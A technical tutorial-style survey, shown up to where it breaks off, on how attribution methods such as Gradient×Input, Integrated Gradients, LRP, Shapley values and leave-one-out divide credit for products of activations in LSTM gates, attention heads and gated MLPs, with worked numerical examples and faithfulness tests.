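# Attribution through multiplicative interactions in LSTMs, attention and gated MLPs

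## Attribution methods and the places where networks multiply activations

An attribution method takes one output of a trained neural network and gives each input a score for how much it contributed to that output. If the network labels film reviews as positive or negative, the output might be its score for "positive" and the inputs would be the words of one review. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels. A doctor could use these scores to see which part of a scan led to a network's diagnosis, and developers use them to find networks that reach the right answer for a bad reason. The same methods can also score internal parts of a network, such as a single neuron.

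*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines attribution for a network represented as a function $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of an input, such as a black image. An attribution relative to $x'$ is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$.

Attribution is easy in a network that only adds, because each term of a weighted sum is one input's share of the output. Three common designs also multiply numbers that both depend on the input: the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time; the attention head, which moves information between words in a transformer; and the gated multilayer perceptron (gated MLP), which processes each word position separately in many recent language models. A product does not split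 into one term per factor, so attribution methods need another rule to divide the credit.

### Three ways to compute the scores

Gradient × Input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Language models represent a word as a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and the word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in that vector.

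The slope at one point can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, and so is the score, although $x$ is the only input there is. Their own method, Integrated Gradients (IG), averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

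$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. IG scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness or conservation. The method's drawbacks are its computing time, which Sundararajan and colleagues put at 20 to 300 calls to the network, and its dependence on the choice of baseline.

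Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backward instead. It starts with the output value, treats it as a quantity called relevance, and passes that quantity down one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. Each kind of layer has its own rule. For a linear layer, in which input $x_i$ reaches unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, the usual choice is the epsilon rule:

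$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_k x_k w_{kj}\right)}\, R_j$$

Each input to a unit receives relevance in proportion to the term it added, and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For a function that acts on each number separately, $y_i = g(x_i)$, the identity rule passes all the relevance from output to input: $R(x_i) = R(y_i)$. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) point out in *XAI for Transformers* that LRP requires relevance to be conserved at every layer and even at every neuron. In practice, $\varepsilon$ and the constant (bias) terms that most layers add absorb a little relevance.

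These methods all give the same attributions on a linear function. Let $y = 2a + 3b$ with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, so $y = 11$.

- Gradient × Input gives $4 \cdot 2 = 8$ to $a$ and $1 \cdot 3 = 3$ to $b$.
- IG with a baseline of zero gives the same, because the slopes are constant along the line.
- LRP starts with 11 and gives $a$ the fraction 8/11 and $b$ the fraction 3/11, which again makes 8 and 3 if $\varepsilon$ is negligible.
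- Setting $a$ to zero lowers $y$ by 8, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 3.

The slopes alone, 2 and 3, would rank $b$ above $a$. This ranking shows which input to change for the largest effect. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls such scores "local" and uses "global" only for scores that measure what an input's presence adds compared with a baseline.

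They also proved the limits of this agreement. Ideally, the scores of any group of inputs would sum to the drop in the output when that group is removed. The methods above achieve this for groups of every size only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, because one score per input cannot also represent interactions between inputs. Some pairs of methods still coincide in nonlinear models. For instance, LRP with the epsilon rule equals Gradient × Input in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible. That result covers only networks without multiplicative units.

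### Where LSTMs, attention heads and gated MLPs multiply

Every layer multiplies activations, which change with the input, by weights, which are fixed after training. Attributing these products is simple because the activation gets all the credit. It is harder when both factors are activations, because the credit could go to either or both.

An LSTM carries a memory, the cell state $c_t$, from one step of the sequence to the next. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, write the standard cell as follows, with $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, $h_t$ for the cell's output, $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function (which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1) and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

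$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g) \\
c_t &= \underbrace{f_t \odot c_{t-1}}_{\text{product}} + \underbrace{i_t \odot g_t}_{\text{product}} \\
h_t &= \underbrace{o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)}_{\text{product}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the new candidate $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory leaves the cell. In each product the gate sets how much passes and the other factor, the signal, is what passes. Three products per step sounds modest, but they pile up. Starting from an empty memory and substituting each step into the next gives

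$$c_T = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{k+1}\right) \odot i_k \odot g_k$$

In a twenty-word sentence, the first word's candidate reaches the final memory multiplied by one input gate and nineteen forget gates, and each forget gate depends on later words.

An attention head computes three vectors for each position $j$ from its embedding $x_j$: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, each the product of $x_j$ with a weight matrix. Position $i$ then collects information from the positions it can see:

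$$
z_{ij} = \frac{\overbrace{q_i \cdot k_j}^{\text{product}}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad
a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}}, \qquad
o_i = \sum_j \underbrace{a_{ij}\, v_j}_{\text{product}}
$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The middle step, the softmax, turns the matching scores $z_{ij}$ into attention weights that are positive and add up to one. Each weight depends on the scores of all positions, so the softmax is not an element-wise function and the identity rule does not cover it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) separates the head into a query-key circuit, which determines where it reads, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it writes. The product $a_{ij} v_j$ combines the two. Ali and colleagues describe the attention weight in this product as a gating term, so in LSTM vocabulary the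 weight is the gate and the value is the signal. In $q_i \cdot k_j$ the two factors play the same role, so neither is a gate. A token can influence the result through both circuits. Without the softmax, each term of the sum would contain $x_j$ twice, through its key and its value, and $x_i$ once.

After attention, a transformer layer applies an MLP to each position. The older kind, which Ferrando and colleagues write as $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$ with an element-wise function $g$, contains no product of activations. The gated kind has two branches that read the same vector:

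$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\underbrace{\phi(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot x W_{\text{up}}}_{\text{product}}\big)\, W_{\text{down}}$$

$\phi$ is usually SiLU, $\phi(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, or the similar GELU. SiLU has no upper limit and dips slightly below zero, so this gate can amplify its signal or reverse its sign, whereas an LSTM's sigmoid gate stays between 0 and 1 and can only scale its signal down. Where $\phi$ is close to linear, the layer is close to a quadratic function of $x$.

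Current transformers also multiply activations when they normalize them before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations $x$ and divides by their standard deviation $s(x)$. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods multiply $x$ by a factor that depends on every entry of $x$. Doubling all the activations halves that factor and leaves the result unchanged, which is why Gradient × Input loses almost all its relevance in these layers.

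| Where | Product | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell | $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ | forget gate | old cell state |
| LSTM cell | $i_t \odot g_t$ | input gate | candidate |
| LSTM cell | $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ | output gate | new cell state, squashed by tanh |
| Attention head | $q_i \cdot k_j$ | none | none |
| Attention head | $a_{ij} v_j$ | attention weight | value |
| Gated MLP | $\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}$ | gate branch | up branch |
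| LayerNorm | $\frac{1}{s(x)} \cdot (x - \text{mean})$ | scaling factor | centred activations |

### How to test an attribution

Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Looking at the heatmaps does not show which method is right. People tend to prefer the heatmap that matches their own expectations, as Ancona and colleagues warn, and the network may have used the input differently. Researchers want to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the scores reflect what the model does with a particular input. Checking that the scores add up to the output is quick, but it is a weak test because a method that assigned the whole output to the first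 word of every sentence would pass.

Leave-one-out (LOO) removes one input and records the change:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

For text, removal can mean deleting the word or setting its embedding to zero; the latter is also called occlusion. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses LOO as the reference for judging faster methods. LOO depends only on the function the network computes, not on the order of its internal steps, and it equals LRP on a purely linear network. However, it needs a separate forward pass for every input, which makes it too slow for routine use on large models.

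Occlusion misses joint effects. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant" and either word is enough for a positive label, removing one changes nothing, so both may score close to zero. Ancona and colleagues measured this by removing random groups of inputs and comparing the change in the output with the sum of the group's scores. Occlusion was exact for single inputs, by definition, but the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew in every experiment.

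Deletion curves test a whole ranking. The experimenter removes inputs one after another, most relevant first (MoRF), and plots the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the curve drops fast. Removing the least relevant first (LeRF) should leave the output nearly intact for a long time. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), where the inputs are genes, combines the areas under the two curves into one number:

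$$\Delta A = A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}$$

A random ranking scores about zero. The score is the difference between the two curves because a half-deleted input is unlike anything in the training data, and the resulting damage to the output affects both curves.

Subtraction reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of could separate the side effects of altering the data from a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method. The result also depends on what replaces a deleted pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), a study on 10,000 small images, Gradient × Input came first under MoRF when the replacement was the mean colour, but SHAP came first when it was a random colour. The LeRF rankings were consistent across both replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026)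 and *MambaLIFT* (2026) both run their tests with two kinds of replacement for this reason. Switching to another deletion test doesn't solve the problem, since *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats word deletion, pixel flipping and insertion curves (which add inputs instead of removing them) as variations on one criterion with the same flaws.

The result of a deletion test also depends on how many inputs are removed. On one handwritten digit, Ancona and colleagues found that removing the pixels occlusion ranked highest lowered the output more at first, but after about 20 removals IG's ranking had lowered it more. A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a gate deserved half of a product's relevance or a tenth, unless the difference changes some input's rank.

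Retraining the network on data with the top-ranked inputs masked solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the new network has seen such data. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though a very computationally demanding one. Another drawback is that it tests a different network from the one whose output needed explaining.

When the correct scores for a task are known, attribution methods can be tested without trusting one of them as the reference. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory cell on sequences in which only two numbers, $n_a$ and $n_b$, matter. Fifty networks learned to output $n_a + n_b$ and fifty learned to output $n_a - n_b$. Correct scores for subtraction should increase linearly with $n_a$, decrease linearly with $n_b$ and be zero everywhere else. Occlusion was almost perfect on addition. On subtraction, its scores had a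 correlation of 0.99 with $n_a$ but only −0.69 with $n_b$, where −1 would be correct, and only 25% of the relevance fell on the two positions that mattered. Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks gave wrong outputs when one number was missing, because they had always seen two in training. If so, occlusion correctly measured what the network does without a number, but this was a poor guide to what the number had contributed, which is a reason for caution when LOO is used as the reference.

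Arras and colleagues consider their task a necessary but not sufficient test. The right answer is a sum or a difference, so although the LSTM multiplies internally, the task doesn't test how a method divides credit for a true product. For a network that outputs $n_a \cdot n_b$, there would be no agreed division of credit to compare with. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant closer to real use. Researchers plant a telltale word in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. This gives solid evidence about one strong cue, but doesn't test subtler ones.

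Activation patching tests a network's internal components by intervening on them. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". This shows what that activation causes, and the experimenter can patch a gate and its signal separately. But the result is specific to that pair of inputs, and a component with the same activation in both runs will show no effect, however important it is. The separate effects also don't fully divide the credit between components. In a product $gs$, replacing $g$ by $g'$ changes the product by $(g'-g)s$, and replacing $s$ by $s'$ changes it by $g(s'-s)$. Replacing both adds a further $(g'-g)(s'-s)$, which belongs to neither factor alone.

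*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three accepted criteria and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One criterion, sufficiency, keeps only the inputs an explanation selects and measures how little the output drops. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those inputs and measures how much the output drops. These two can disagree even on a small function such as $f = \max(a, b)\cdot\frac{1+c}{2}$, where $c$ acts as a gate. Let all three inputs equal 1, so that $f = 1$, and suppose one explanation selects $a$ and another selects $c$. Keeping only $a$ leaves 0.5 and keeping only $c$ leaves 0, so $a$ scores better on sufficiency. Deleting $a$ changes nothing, because $b$ takes over, while deleting $c$ halves the output, so $c$ scores better on comprehensiveness.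 The criteria differ in what they take an explanation to claim about the model and in which altered inputs they count as evidence for that claim, so Shanklin and colleagues do not treat such reversals as measurement error.

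## How credit for one product can be divided

Let $z = a \cdot b$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, so that $z = 12$, and call $a$ the gate and $b$ the signal. (A real LSTM gate would lie between 0 and 1, but whole numbers are easier to follow.)

The slope of $z$ with respect to each factor is the other factor, so Gradient × Input assigns $3 \cdot 4 = 12$ to $a$ and $4 \cdot 3 = 12$ to $b$. The total is 24, twice the output. LOO gives the same scores because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero.

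IG with a baseline of zero gives half as much. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$, the slope with respect to $a$ rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so the score for $a$ is $3 \cdot 2 = 6$. The slope with respect to $b$ averages 1.5, so the score for $b$ is $4 \cdot 1.5 = 6$.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, give the same result. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the factors to their real values one at a time, and averages each factor's effect over all possible orders. Whichever of $a$ and $b$ is switched first adds nothing and the other adds 12, so each factor averages 6.

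LRP needs a rule for the product. The signal-take-all rule gives 0 to $a$ and 12 to $b$, and the equal-split rule gives 6 to each. A third rule divides the relevance in proportion to size, which makes about 5.1 for $a$ and 6.9 for $b$. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, list a version of this rule that compares the pre-activations $u_g$ and $u_s$, the values that enter the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh:

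$$R_g = \frac{u_g}{u_g + u_s}\,R_p, \qquad R_s = \frac{u_s}{u_g + u_s}\,R_p$$

Here $R_p$ is the relevance of the product. When the pre-activations have opposite signs, the shares can become very large. With $u_g = 2$ and $u_s = -1.9$, the gate receives $20R_p$ and the signal receives $-19R_p$. Another variant uses absolute values to avoid negative shares.

| Method | Credit to $a = 3$ | Credit to $b = 4$ | Total |
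|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| IG, baseline zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley values, baseline zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal-split rule | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Signal-take-all rule | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| In proportion to size | 5.1 | 6.9 | 12 |

### The joint term

A baseline other than zero makes it easier to see where the methods part ways. As in activation patching, changing both factors has a joint effect on top of the two separate ones. If the factors start at $a'$ and $b'$, the change in the product is

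$$ab - a'b' = \underbrace{(a-a')\,b'}_{\text{only } a \text{ changes}} + \underbrace{a'\,(b-b')}_{\text{only } b \text{ changes}} + \underbrace{(a-a')(b-b')}_{\text{joint term}}$$

The methods differ in how they handle the joint term. With $a' = 1$ and $b' = 2$, the product rises by 10, of which 4 is due to $a$ alone, 2 is due to $b$ alone and 4 is joint.

- LOO, which now resets one factor to its baseline, gives $a$ a score of $(a-a')\,b = 8$ and $b$ a score of $a\,(b-b') = 6$. Each score contains the whole joint term, so the total is 14. Multiplying the slopes at the input by the distances from the baseline gives the same scores.
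- IG and Shapley values give each factor half of the joint term, which makes 6 and 4.
- Signal-take-all treats the gate as if it had been at 3 all along. With $a' = a$, the first part and the joint term both vanish, and what remains belongs to the signal.

With a baseline of zero, the first two parts are zero and the joint part is the entire product, which is why the methods disagree so widely on $3 \cdot 4$.

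Economists faced the same problem before machine learning researchers did. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes a company whose spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the end point gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. Shapley values are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86. When investment analysts work out whether a portfolio did well because of its returns or because of how it spread its money, they usually report the joint term as a separate "slack" item. Sun and Sundararajan object that this item makes the total correct but offers no insight.

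They looked instead for a division that leaves nothing over and meets five further conditions:

- A variable that doesn't affect the output gets nothing.
- If a function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- Relabelling the variables doesn't change their shares.
- If the function never falls when a variable rises, a rise in that variable never gets a negative share.
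- Changing a variable's unit or zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the shares.

They proved that exactly one method meets all of these for every multilinear function, meaning a function in which no variable appears twice in the same term. On such functions, IG (which economists call the Aumann–Shapley method) and Shapley values are both equivalent to this method. For $3 \cdot 4$, it gives each factor a credit of 6.

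Without the relabelling condition, the remaining conditions also allow methods that favour some orders of switching over others. One such method, which always switches the gate before the signal, gives the gate 0 and the signal 12 on our product, the same as signal-take-all. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether a gate and its signal should be treated equally, and we can't determine that from the mathematics of the product.

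IG and Shapley values also disagree when a variable appears twice in a term. For $f = x^2 y$ and a baseline of zero, IG gives two thirds of the output to $x$ and one third to $y$, while Shapley values give half to each. Attention contains such terms because a token can enter the same term through both its key and its value.

### Why Gradient × Input doubles a product

A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^k$. A product of two inputs has degree 2. Differentiating $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$ with respect to $c$ and then setting $c = 1$ gives Euler's theorem, which *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) applies to neural networks:

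$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = k\, f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores. In a ReLU network without biases, $k$ is 1 and the scores add up to the output. Normalization without a stabilizing constant has degree 0, which is why it loses relevance. A product of three inputs has degree 3, so its scores add up to three times the output. Stacking layers makes this worse because their degrees multiply. Three stacked layers that each multiply two linear branches have degree $2^3 = 8$, and their scores add up to eight times the output.

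Biases break homogeneity, but *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proved a version of the doubling that allows for them by counting each bias as an additional input. If each of two functions has scores that add up to its output when the biases' scores are included, the scores for their product add up to exactly twice the product's output.

Dividing all the scores by $k$ at the end would not correct them in a real network, because the network mixes terms of different degrees. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which can give a function such as $x + x^2$, where the score for the $x$ term is right but the score for the $x^2$ term is doubled. Sigmoids and softmax have no degree, so there is no $k$ to divide by.

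The doubling can also change which input ranks first. Let $f = ab + c$ with $a = 3$, $b = 4$ and $c = 10$, so $f = 22$. Gradient × Input and LOO both score $a$, $b$ and $c$ as 12, 12 and 10, which puts $c$ last. The equal-split rule scores them 6, 6 and 10, which puts $c$ first. In a deletion test, removing $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order reduces the output to 10, then 10, then 0. Removing $c$ first and then $a$ and $b$ reduces it to 12, then 0, then 0. LOO identifies the most damaging single removal, but the equal-split ranking produces the steeper curve overall because removing $b$ has no effect once $a$ is gone.

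When both factors depend on the same input, Gradient × Input no longer agrees with LOO. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example in which one number $X = 3$ produces a query $Q = 4X = 12$ and a key $K = 5X = 15$. Their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero removes all 180, but the gradient estimate is

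$$3 \cdot (4 \cdot 15 + 12 \cdot 5) = 360$$

The gradient with respect to $X$ is the sum of its effect through the query, with the key fixed, and its effect through the key, with the query fixed. Edin and colleagues therefore divide the gradient by the number of factors wherever queries are multiplied by keys, attention weights by values, or one branch of a gated MLP by the other.

Halving gives the exact change in this example only because the replacement value is zero. If $X$ changes from 3 to 2 instead, the product falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100. The ordinary gradient estimate is 120, half of that is 60, and averaging the slope along the path, as IG does, gives exactly 100. The ordinary gradient is the better estimate for small changes, and halving becomes accurate only as the replacement approaches zero.

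### Arguments for an equal split

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to the products inside attention. For a product of $N$ factors, its rule gives each factor $1/N$ of the relevance, and the paper derives this rule in two ways.

The Shapley argument uses a baseline of zero, so the product stays at zero until all $N$ factors are present. This makes the factors interchangeable, and Shapley values give interchangeable inputs equal shares. The shares must add up to the output, so each factor gets $f/N$.

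The other argument approximates the product by a linear function at the actual input, using a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + \tilde b = N f(x) + \tilde b$$

Each of the $N$ terms equals the full product, so the constant $\tilde b$ must be $-(N-1)\,f(x)$ for the terms and the constant to sum to $f(x)$. For $3 \cdot 4$, the terms are 12 and 12 and the constant is −12. Spreading the constant evenly subtracts 6 from each term and leaves 6 for each factor. Dropping the constant and rescaling the terms to sum to 12 also gives 6 and 6.

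Both arguments assume equality from the start. The Shapley argument sets all factors to the same baseline, and the Taylor argument expands around a point where all the terms are equal. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also use a Taylor expansion, but they expand around the nearest point where the product is zero and arrive at signal-take-all. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at any such point, and at the nearest one the gate keeps its current value. The gate therefore receives no credit and the signal receives all of it, exactly if the signal passes through no tanh and approximately otherwise.

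This argument depends on the gate being a sigmoid, which never reaches zero. If both factors could reach zero, the point nearest $(3, 4)$ with a product of zero would be $(0, 4)$, and the smaller factor would get all the credit. A softmax attention weight also stays above zero, but the SiLU gate of a gated MLP does reach zero, so the argument for signal-take-all doesn't apply to that gate.

Conservation doesn't determine how to divide the credit either. Mehri and colleagues proved that scaling the gradients through the two factors by any weights that add up to 1 restores the correct total. Weights of one half give the equal-split rule, and weights of 0 and 1 hold one factor constant. They use one half when each factor conserves relevance by itself, because this keeps information from both paths. If one factor doesn't, they hold it constant. In transformers, they therefore pass gradients only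 through the values in attention but split them equally between the branches of a gated MLP.

An attention head adds up many products, so its rule needs two steps. In the notation of the previous section, entry $p$ of the head's output is $o_{ip} = \sum_j a_{ij} v_{jp}$. The epsilon rule first divides the relevance of $o_{ip}$ among the terms of the sum, and then the equal-split rule divides each term between its attention weight and its value. The attention weight receives

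$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\,R(o_{ip})$$

Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.5 on two positions whose values are 4 and 8. The output is $2 + 4 = 6$. Splitting each product equally between its weight and value gives 1 to each factor at the first position and 2 to each at the second, for a total of 6. Applying the epsilon rule separately to the weights and the values, without the 2 in the denominator, would assign a total of 12. Achtibat and colleagues show that two earlier adaptations of LRP to transformers failed to conserve relevance for this reason.

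### Products of three factors

A problem with the equal-split rule is that when a network multiplies three numbers in two steps, the credit each number receives depends on which two are multiplied first. Take $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$, an example from You et al. If the network computes $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the bracket, then divides the bracket's 12 into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If the network computes $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$, the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each.

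| Method | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 | Credit to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| IG, baseline zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two computations always give the same output, so LRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Earlier work had found such violations in how LRP treats ReLU and batch normalization, and You and colleagues extended the finding to products.

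Halving the credit at each step keeps the total correct but makes the shares depend on the order of the steps. Plain Gradient × Input, which does not halve, gives 24 to each factor under both bracketings. Signal-take-all also avoids the dependence if the same factor counts as the signal throughout, since that factor receives all 24 either way. Applying the rule of Achtibat and colleagues once, to all three factors together, gives 8 each and agrees with IG, but this requires first identifying the two steps as one product.

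You and colleagues also tested the effect on MNIST images of handwritten digits, which they shrank to 14 × 14 pixels. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. A network can then compute the output as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$, where the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions. They built one network of each kind with the same weights, so both computed the same function and classified 85% of the images correctly.

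The equal-split rule gives different results for these networks. In $(QK^\top)V$, the values receive half the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each. In $Q(K^\top V)$, the queries receive half and the keys and values a quarter each. The reading position supplies only the query, so it receives a quarter of the term's relevance in the first network and half in the second, and the position it reads from receives the rest.

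The AttnLRP maps of the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, whereas the IG maps were identical. Neither method matched LOO. The correlation with LOO was −0.37 for IG, and for AttnLRP it was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other. IG satisfies implementation invariance by design, so You and colleagues conclude that this property is necessary for faithful attribution but doesn't guarantee it.

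IG and LOO should disagree somewhat here. In a term of the form $x_i x_j^2$, LOO gives the whole term to each pixel, while IG gives one third to $x_i$ and two thirds to $x_j$. This difference doesn't explain why the correlation is negative. That may be partly because You and colleagues scaled each map to add up to 1 before comparing them. If a map's scores have a negative sum, this scaling reverses all their signs.

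The figure of 0.79 applies only to linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents regrouping. You et al. suspect that similar problems exist there and suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit, but they have not tested either idea.

### Limits on one score per factor

You and colleagues also cite a theoretical result: no method that scores individual inputs can faithfully explain polynomials with correlated inputs. The result comes from You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, and it holds under specific assumptions:

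- Every input is 0 or 1, the input to explain consists entirely of ones, and removing an input sets it to 0.
- The error for a set of removed inputs is the absolute difference between the drop in the output and the sum of the set's scores.
- The total error is the sum of these differences over all possible sets.
- Inputs count as correlated if the polynomial multiplies them together. The proof makes no use of how they vary in any data.

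When the product of two inputs is 1, removing either input or both lowers the output by 1. To match these changes, the two inputs' scores would each have to be 1 and also sum to 1. This is impossible, and the smallest possible total error is 1.

This test does not distinguish between the rules for $3 \cdot 4$, because each has a total error of 12, the corresponding minimum. Equal splitting is off by 6 for each single removal and exact when both factors are removed. Signal-take-all is off by 12 when only the gate is removed and exact otherwise. LOO is exact for each single removal and off by 12 when both factors are removed.

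With three factors, the total errors differ. For $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4$, LOO has a total error of 120, while any non-negative scores that add up to 24 have a total error of 72, whether they are 8, 8 and 8 or 6, 6 and 12. Conserving divisions therefore do better than LOO on this test, but the test doesn't distinguish between them. The minimum error is 48, which a score of 12 for each factor achieves, but these scores add up to 36 and so don't conserve the product.

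You, Qu and colleagues also conjecture that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of inputs, based on a curve fitted to computed values for 2 to 20 inputs. The number of sets grows exponentially too. For a product of 20 inputs, their curve gives a total error of about 185,000 across more than a million sets, an average of about 0.18 of the output per set.

The result also depends on whether the test inserts or deletes inputs. Under insertion, a single product stays at zero until every input is present, so giving every input a score of zero is wrong only for the full set. For insertion, You, Qu and colleagues needed a sum of two overlapping products to obtain a comparable bound. Scoring each group of multiplied inputs as a unit eliminates both kinds of error, which is one reason some methods score pairs of inputs.

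A separate theorem, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), limits what can be inferred from scores that do add up. It applies to methods, including IG and Shapley values, that satisfy conservation and attribute a sum of functions by adding the attributions of each function. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether its output rises or falls with one feature. If the class of possible models is rich enough, the test's true positive rate and true negative rate add up to at most 1, which is no better than guessing. This is because, for any list of scores and either hypothesis, the class contains a model that has those scores and satisfies that hypothesis.

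## Gates in LSTMs

An LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal three times at every step, so the effects of a product rule compound as relevance travels back towards the first word. Relevance that reaches a gate passes on to the current input, the previous output $h_{t-1}$ and the bias, which together determine the gate's value.

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced the signal-take-all rule for LSTM gates, which gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layers above it, so the gate's value still affects the scores. In practice, the rule treats the gate as a constant weight. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras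 and colleagues compared this rule with the equal-split rule, the proportional rule, and a variant of the proportional rule that uses absolute values.

### One memory update under four rules

Take a single memory cell with a forget gate of 0.9, an old memory of 1.0, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.8. The new memory is

$$c = 0.9 \cdot 1.0 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3$$

Suppose the new memory has a relevance of 1.3. The epsilon rule divides this between the two products in the sum, giving 0.9 to the first and 0.4 to the second. Each product rule then divides these amounts between the gate and the signal.

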